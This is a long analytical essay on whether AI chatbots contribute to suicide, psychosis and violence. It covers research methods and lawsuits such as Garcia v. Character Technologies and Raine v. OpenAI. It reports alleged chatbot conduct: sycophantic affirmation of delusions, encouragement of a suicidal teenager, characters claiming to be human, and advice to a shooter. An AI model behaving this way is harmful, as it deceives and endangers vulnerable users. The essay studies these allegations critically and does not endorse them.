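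Of the 28 American cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Those months made up 57 per cent of the period searched, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. Growing use of chatbots and greater awareness among doctors could easily explain the other eight. More interestingly, 17 of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use was harmless. People who are just becoming ill may be especially vulnerable, although doctors may also question new patients more thoroughly about what they have been doing.

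None of these studies compares suicide among chatbot users and similar non-users. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues concluded in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (August 2026) that chatbots' effect on young people's suicide risk was unknown.

### Why counting deaths cannot answer the question

About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If a billion people use chatbots and have the same average risk, about 90,000 of them will die by suicide in a year, or nearly 250 a day, even if chatbots have no effect. Many will have used a chatbot shortly before, and some will have told it how they felt, so a list of such deaths would be no better evidence of harm than the list of Dungeons & Dragons players was.

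If chatbots raised the risk by 1 per cent, there would be 900 more deaths a year, but nothing would distinguish them from the other 90,000. Chance typically moves a total of this size by about 300, so researchers would notice an extra 900 only if they knew almost exactly how many deaths to expect. In the United States, the suicide rate rose by 37 per cent between 2000 and 2018, an average of 1.8 per cent a year, before ChatGPT existed.

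A 1 per cent fall would be just as hard to see, and chatbots could also contribute to some deaths while preventing others.

A randomised trial would deal with self-selection, but it would have to be enormous. The table shows roughly how many people each of the two groups would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase.

| Increase in risk | Counting suicides over a year | Counting users with signs of suicidal intent over a week |
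|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.75 billion | 105 million |
| 10% | 18 million | 1.1 million |
| 50% | 870,000 | 52,000 |
| 100% | 260,000 | 16,000 |

No trial could detect a 1 per cent rise in deaths, because it would need 3.5 billion people. The last column uses OpenAI's rate of 0.15 per cent, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could run trials of most of the sizes listed there. It could introduce a new safeguard, or a less sycophantic model, to randomly chosen users first and compare them with users who don't have it yet. It could not ethically give people a version it believed to be dangerous.

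Counting the warning signs that software detects is an imperfect substitute for counting deaths. If a safeguard answers every mention of suicide with the same helpline message, users may stop mentioning it without feeling any better. Researchers would therefore also need to link accounts to hospital and death records, with proper privacy protections. Even then, they could detect only a fairly large effect on deaths, but they could study the people most at risk, such as those who have recently left psychiatric hospital. Suicide is much more common in this group, so the study would need far fewer participants.

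OpenAI could also study the effects of its sycophantic update to GPT-4o by comparing the same users' conversations before, during and after the update. The company chose when to release it and withdrew it within days, so users' moods did not determine who received it.

### What the logs make possible

Researchers who studied *13 Reasons Why* didn't know whether the young people who died had watched it. A chat log records what the user wrote, what the chatbot replied, and when. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians used a patient's log to see how the chatbot had endorsed his beliefs. They concluded that the chatbot was one of several influences on his illness, not the main cause.

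A large collection of chat logs might show what would have happened if a chatbot had replied differently, which a single log can't. Chatbots usually generate their words partly at random, so two users in similar states who write similar things can receive different replies by chance. Researchers could compare what happened to users after good and bad replies. They would have to match the earlier conversations closely, since a long and troubled conversation may make bad replies more likely.

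Studying whole conversations also matters because the danger may build gradually. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. According to Zuromski and colleagues, most tests of how safely chatbots respond to suicide risk send a model one invented message and grade the answer. They add that models perform worse when someone reveals the risk indirectly or little by little, as adolescents often do.

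The companies hold nearly all the logs, so Moore and colleagues had to recruit volunteers. They want companies to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. Borderline cases would be particularly useful, because researchers can't identify warning signs by studying only people who came to harm.

### Old weaknesses and new ones

Much of the evidence on chatbots still starts with press reports. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found 71 news articles that described only 36 separate cases, so counting articles would have nearly doubled the apparent number. Self-selection is as much of a problem as it was for games and feeds, especially in studies of heavy users. Experimenters still measure outcomes that are some way from the harms people fear, such as illness, although being less willing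 to apologise is a more realistic outcome than a blast of noise.

Research practice has improved, though. The Cheng, Hackenburg and Velez teams all registered their plans in advance, which leaves less room for the selective analysis that distorted the early work on violent games. Their samples were also much larger than in most of the older experiments, and it is easy to randomly assign people to a chatbot.

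Chatbots now change faster than researchers can publish studies of them, whereas comic books stayed much the same while psychologists argued about them. *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users' psychotic ideations*, in Psychiatric News, describes a test of two versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI has since replaced. With the free version, the odds that a response would be rated less appropriate were 43 times as high for psychotic prompts as for ordinary ones. With a newer paid version, they were nine times as high.

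## The chatbot lawsuits and the defences that earlier media won with

In October 2024, families began suing chatbot makers over deaths, before researchers had any good estimate of whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide. The companies have relied on the rulings that protected Dungeons & Dragons, rock lyrics and video games. Judges have mostly decided only whether the suits may continue, so nearly everything the families say about the conversations is still an allegation.

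### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Users of the Character.AI app chat with software characters modelled on fictional people, celebrities or professionals. They can also give themselves a "persona", which affects how the characters treat them. Megan Garcia's son downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October, Garcia sued the app's maker (Character Technologies), its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing power and later rehired the founders.

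Garcia alleged that her son became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He left his basketball team and did worse at school, and a therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In his last messages, he told one character he would come home to her, and the chatbot encouraged him. Those messages did not mention suicide, but Garcia said characters had talked about it earlier.

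In the Dungeons & Dragons case, the boy's mother had noticed nothing wrong. In the chatbot case, the parents and a therapist had noticed that something was wrong, but the fullest record of the boy's thoughts was on the company's servers.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2025. Its three main arguments, according to Calvert's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (2025), were that courts had consistently thrown out claims over harmful speech in other media, that users had a right to receive the chatbots' speech, and that product liability did not cover a service or ideas. The company cited the suits over Dungeons & Dragons and Ozzy Osbourne's song, and its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference", according to Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025). The company conceded in its motion that chatbots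 were new but said the principles requiring dismissal were "long settled", as quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Her *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) shows how a judge can avoid following the older cases. It doesn't establish why the boy died, because she had to treat Garcia's factual allegations as true at that stage.

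Garcia argued that the company owed her son a duty because it controlled the app and aimed it at children. Conway found no authority for this. Florida hospitals must protect suicidal patients because they can confine and watch them, and Character Technologies had no such control over the boy. But Florida also requires anyone who creates a general, foreseeable risk, and can control it, to take reasonable care to reduce it. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of such a risk. Google had refused to release the founders' chatbot, citing its safety policies, and some of its employees had warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words. Conway found this enough to impose a duty. In *Watters*, by contrast, the judges had asked whether TSR could have foreseen one boy's death.

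Conway accepted the rule from *Watters* and the Paducah case that words and ideas are not products, but she allowed product claims about the app's design. The app did not check users' ages or give them a way to report a problem or exclude indecent content. It also gave characters human mannerisms, such as stuttering and a display that imitated typing. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of" these alleged defects.

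That reasoning overlooks part of Garcia's complaint. A missing age check may explain how a 14-year-old came to be using the app, but Garcia was also complaining about what the chatbots wrote to the boy. In a case about Netflix, another court had reasoned that there would be no claim without the content. A judge who took the same view here could have dismissed much more of Garcia's case.

Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She let Garcia pursue claims that the company had deceived users with characters that insisted they were real people, that Google had supplied a component of the app, and that Google had knowingly helped distribute a defective product.

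### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, comparing it to a beer seller who had challenged a law on behalf of would-be customers. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought it had only listed other protected media, such as video games, without explaining how a chatbot resembled them or why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She cited Justice Barrett's doubts about whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to AI, and said she was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage.

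Some people described this refusal to decide as a ruling. Garcia's lawyer, for example, told Courthouse News that a court had ruled for the first time that "AI chat is not speech".

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech organisation, called the judge's analysis "cursory" and urged her to allow an immediate appeal. FIRE argued that the law must protect AI output as it protects expression that people create with any other tool. This argument works well for someone who uses a chatbot to draft a speech, but less well for Garcia's son, because he was the audience.

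The company's better argument for him, which the National Constitution Center quotes, was that listeners have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source". Calvert points out that a court which accepts this doesn't have to decide whether the chatbot or its creators are speaking.

On the other side, TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the court that chatbot output should not count as speech because it comes from statistical methods and lacks human intent. The clinic added that copyright law does not protect works without a human author either. The comparison with copyright is weak, because copyright exists to reward authors, whereas free speech law also protects readers. A law banning chatbots from criticising the government would threaten free speech even though no human had chosen the words.

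Appeal courts will therefore probably give chatbots' output some protection, but that need not defeat every claim for damages. A doctor's advice is speech too, and patients can sue if it is careless.

No appeal court decided the question in this case. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. By then Character Technologies had stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. Other judges can cite Conway's order, but they don't have to follow it.

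### Raine and the coordinated California cases

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide that April sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also said OpenAI could have detected and stopped dangerous conversations and sent them to staff for review, since its software already blocked requests for copyrighted material. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence.

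OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said ChatGPT had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. It also said he had evaded the chatbot's safeguards and broken its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's consent.

A hundred referrals would be good evidence that the safeguards often worked. But they would also make it hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, and they aren't evidence of what the chatbot said in its other replies. Either side could build a persuasive case from selected messages, so a jury would need to see the whole log.

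Other suits followed, and in February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to have one judge manage 12 California cases together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), he noted that OpenAI supported the plan and the boy's parents opposed it. He paused the cases until a trial judge could take over and did not consider whether the claims were sound.

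The plaintiffs who had asked for coordination brought seven of the 12 cases. Four concerned deaths, and three came from people who said ChatGPT had harmed them. These plaintiffs objected to how ChatGPT adapted to its users, alleging that OpenAI had fostered dependency through "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details" and through sycophancy that mirrored and affirmed users' emotions. Garcia's product claim, by contrast, had survived largely because of design choices that were the same for every user, such as the lack of an age check.

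*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits on 14 October and expected them to join the coordinated cases. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old boy from Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, his father said that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions. He believes ChatGPT convinced his son that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

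The count alone can't show this, because a chatbot would repeat such words whether it was feeding a boy's preoccupation or answering questions about Aristotle.

### Suits over killings

In August 2025 a 56-year-old man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). The son's estate filed a separate federal suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*.

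OpenAI argued that the federal suit overlapped too much with the state one. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected this argument on 13 April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he found the two cases alleged different harms, and Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as seeing "doubt" that the state case would settle the federal one. His ruling concerned where the dispute should proceed and did not address whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

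The suits over two mass shootings differ in what OpenAI allegedly knew. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused, a student, on weapons and on when and where to attack, according to Fortune (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. PBS reports that the widow of one victim sued in May 2026, arguing that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that the police might need to investigate. A survivor filed another suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

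OpenAI has denied wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the widow's suit. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company.

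Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends OpenAI by arguing that ChatGPT gave neutral information in answer to questions "not obviously asked with murderous intent". That may be true of each question on its own, since plenty of students ask when a building is busiest. But the same question looks more suspicious after others about ammunition, and ChatGPT normally uses the earlier messages in a conversation when it replies. OpenAI therefore can't easily argue that ChatGPT handled each question in isolation, although questions spread over many separate chats would be harder to connect.

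The other case concerns a shooter who attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Seven suits followed in April in a San Francisco federal court. The families allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In September, people who had been present, including students, teachers and a principal, filed another 30 complaints. They accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026). OpenAI has said that it banned the account in 2025 but did not think the activity met its threshold for contacting the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious harm.

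### The states' suits

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over the alleged shortcomings of its chatbot, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The state accused OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and of aiding and abetting mass shooters. In September it asked for an emergency order to stop the company from developing models, according to Bonifacic's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026).

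Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states say ChatGPT has promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, encouraged delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They cite its sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

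The eight states share the same lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, so the number of suits is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. The states have an easier task than the families in one respect. A claim that a company misled the public depends mainly on what the company knew and what it told people, so a state may be able to win one without proving that ChatGPT contributed to any particular death.

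### What a company knows about one user

TSR sold boxed games through shops and had no practical way to find out which customers were fragile, whereas a chatbot company receives its customers' own descriptions of how they feel. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". So a chatbot company can't claim, as TSR could, that it has no way to learn about individual customers.

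A chatbot company can still argue that it did not know what was in the messages it stored, since staff at a company with hundreds of millions of users will never see most conversations. A company is legally liable for helping someone else commit a wrong only if it actually knew about the wrong, not if it merely should have known. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida cited a ruling that disregarding "red flags" on an account did not by itself mean that a bank knew of a fraud. In another case the court cited, a bank's own investigators had examined the accounts and quickly found unusual activity, which was enough to suggest actual knowledge.

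By that reasoning, a company probably does not gain knowledge of a message when a classifier (software that sorts messages into categories, such as self-harm) flags it, but may when an employee examines the flag. This distinction could defeat Florida's charge that OpenAI aided and abetted a shooter, if no employee saw the conversations. It helps much less against a negligence claim, because a reasonable company might be expected to look at what its own software flagged.

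But a company that acted on every flag would make a huge number of mistakes. Suppose that 800 of a chatbot's 800 million users are planning a serious attack. Software that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of everybody else would flag 720 attackers and about 80,000 other people, so over 99 per cent of its flags would be wrong. If employees then read the flagged conversations and correctly dismissed 99 per cent of the mistaken flags, the 720 attackers and about 800 other people would remain, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be right. It would be reasonable to expect the company to do something about those 1,520 people, even though sending the police to 80,000 homes would be reckless.

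The right response also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it wastes a few seconds. An unnecessary police visit can frighten or endanger a person in crisis, and people who fear one may stop confiding in the chatbot, just as the dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* expected patients to stop confiding in therapists. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. That policy is defensible, but privacy doesn't justify giving a suicidal user a worse reply. False alarms and privacy are therefore strong objections to a duty to report users, but weak ones to a duty to answer them with care.

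The Paducah parents lost because a school shooting was too idiosyncratic a reaction to a video game. Suicidal conversations with a chatbot aren't idiosyncratic, since OpenAI itself estimates that more than a million people a week have one. It may be rare for the chatbot to make the user worse, but the estimate doesn't measure that. The companies can also point to the American hospital study, which found very few cases of apparent harm.

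The game makers also benefited from never having heard of the Paducah killer. The Tumbler Ridge families, by contrast, say that OpenAI knew about the shooter. The widow in the Florida State case has a harder case unless she can show that somebody at OpenAI saw the conversations or that its software should have recognised the danger.

### Whether the danger was known

Sheila Watters's only evidence that TSR knew its game was dangerous was that she had read about the danger in newspapers. Families suing chatbot companies can cite the companies' own statements. OpenAI has acknowledged that one update made ChatGPT too sycophantic. On the day the Raine family sued, the company also wrote in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which people in distress may be most likely to have.

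These admissions concern a fault that could do harm, but they aren't evidence that it has. If judges treat every published test as proof that a company knew its product was dangerous, companies will also have a reason to test less or keep the results private.

Early rulings can also make a company look more culpable than it was. The law professor Eric Goldman observes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway inferred Google might have known of a defect from a 2021 decision by the company, but at that stage she could not consider evidence of what Google had done since to correct it.

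### Words, products and incitement

The judges in *Watters* found nothing in the record to show that the game's materials encouraged suicide or even mentioned it. Chatbot companies usually can't say the same of the conversations in these suits. But mentioning suicide isn't the same as encouraging it, and a chatbot has to mention it to refer someone to a suicide helpline. The families will have to show that the replies urged or endorsed suicide, and they should be able to do so from the logs if it happened.

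It is harder to say whether sycophancy is a product defect or an idea. Conway's distinction between the app and the ideas in it works for age checks, but sycophancy consists of words. One way to tell them apart is to imagine changing only the user's belief. If a chatbot agrees with a man that his mother is spying on him, but would also have agreed that she was trustworthy had he written that instead, then the fault his family objects to is the way its replies depend on what he writes, not an opinion about her. A novel can't have this fault, because its text doesn't depend on the reader.

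Lawyers could run this test on the model itself, as researchers already do when they measure sycophancy. A company could answer that the remedy would still change what the chatbot writes, and that courts should be wary of ordering such a change. Conway's order does not resolve this, because it allows claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

If a judge decides that the claim is about protected speech, the incitement test will probably defeat it, because nobody at OpenAI or Character Technologies intended a user to die or chose the chatbot's words. A company would then get more protection the less its employees knew about what its chatbot was writing, which is hard to justify.

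Osbourne's successful defence also fits chatbots poorly because he recorded one song for everyone, long before any particular listener heard it, while a chatbot responds to what one person has just written. In that respect, its replies are more like the messages and phone call for which Michelle Carter went on trial. But Carter knew her boyfriend was ill and frightened, and a court would have to decide whether a company is responsible for a chatbot's message as if an employee had sent it.

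The district judge in *Watters* also thought that gradual influence was less dangerous because it gave other people time to answer it. That is less reassuring when the influence comes through a private conversation. Garcia's son had a therapist, but the therapist did not know about the messages and so could not respond to them.

Users' right to receive speech remains a serious objection. Many people enjoy chatbots that talk like people, and Calvert notes the company's complaint that the changes Garcia wanted would make its chatbots less engaging for everyone. If a court held a publisher liable for one reader's reaction to a book, it would in effect decide what all the other readers could read. This is less true of a chatbot, because the company can change its replies to one distressed user without changing anyone else's. The objection is therefore strong against removing human mannerisms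 from every conversation, but much weaker against a safeguard that starts only when a user seems to be in danger.

Section 230 has played a smaller part in the chatbot suits than in those over social media feeds. The defendants in *Garcia* relied mainly on free speech and on the argument that the app was not a product. A company would have trouble arguing that somebody else provided its chatbot's replies, since they are not posts by other users.

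### The user's own acts

The traditional suicide rule treats the death as the person's own unforeseeable act. A company can hardly call a suicide unforeseeable when its own software had been recommending a helpline in the conversation. If OpenAI's account of more than 100 referrals is right, the referrals help show that the company took care, but they undermine this defence.

The defence is stronger when the user killed someone else. The law generally lets people assume that others won't commit crimes, and the victims in the Florida State and Tumbler Ridge shootings were not necessarily OpenAI's customers. The two Connecticut suits are unusual because one treats the son as someone whose crime came between ChatGPT and the victim, while the other treats him as a victim himself.

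OpenAI can also argue that the user helped write the conversation. Someone who says a question is for a short story, or who keeps rephrasing a request until the chatbot answers, influences the result in a way that no reader influences a novel. Character.AI's users go further by choosing personas and designing characters, although Garcia alleged that the company's own programming and training data mattered more.

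This argument may reduce what a company has to pay, because California courts generally lower damages to reflect the claimant's share of the fault rather than cancel them. It is less likely to excuse the company altogether, because the company could easily foresee that a teenager might pretend to be writing a story. It also doesn't answer a complaint about sycophancy. The plaintiffs say a safer product would have resisted the user's delusions instead of elaborating on them, even if the user supplied every one.

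Even if every other defence fails, the families must prove causation, and researchers still don't know how chatbots affect young people's risk of suicide. If chatbots raised that risk by 5 per cent on average, that figure alone would imply only about a 5 per cent chance that a chatbot caused a particular young user's suicide.

The families will therefore depend heavily on the logs. These can show that a boy's mood changed after certain replies, which is suggestive, but he may have been getting worse anyway. Unlike with Dungeons & Dragons, experts could also feed the same conversation into a safer version of the model to see what it would have written. This would show that a better reply was possible, which matters for whether the company was careless, but not that the boy would have lived if he had received it.

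K.G.M.'s lawyers persuaded a California jury that social media design was a substantial factor in her illness, although researchers disagree about the average effect of social media. She could testify about what had happened to her, whereas parents who sue over a child's death have only the chat logs and what other people remember.

### Duties that legislators have created

Judges decline to create a duty partly because they think legislators should make the rules. California's legislators made some in SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts a video game character only if the character can't discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or anything unrelated to the game.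 Whether the law covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT may depend on how courts interpret "social needs".

As enacted, SB 243 bars a company from offering a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the company must make clear that it isn't. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images or suggestions. From July 2027, the company must report its number of crisis referrals to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year.

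Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They do not have to persuade a judge that the company had a special relationship with the user or could have foreseen this user's reaction, because the legislature has already decided that the company must respond. In some states, breaking a safety law can also help prove ordinary negligence. Conway allowed Garcia to bring such a claim under a Florida law against the sexual exploitation of children.

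SB 243 leaves several old difficulties in place. The claimant still has to show that the violation caused an injury. The main duty is to have a protocol, so a company with a mediocre one may comply. The rules for minors don't apply when a company doesn't know a user's age, so it has little reason to find out. The law also doesn't require anyone to contact parents or the police, so it would not have settled the dispute over Tumbler Ridge. It was enacted after the deaths in *Garcia* and *Raine*.

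New York's law on AI companions took effect two months earlier, in November 2025. It also requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Another California law, AB 316, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

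Companies may challenge such laws as restrictions on speech. After *Brown*, a state that restricts protected speech because of its content needs firm evidence of harm, and the evidence about chatbots is far from firm. California can defend the referrals fairly easily, since a user who sees a helpline notice can keep talking. It would have more trouble defending a broad reading of the duty to prevent "suicide" content, because a cautious company might then stop its chatbot from discussing *The Sorrows of Young Werther*.
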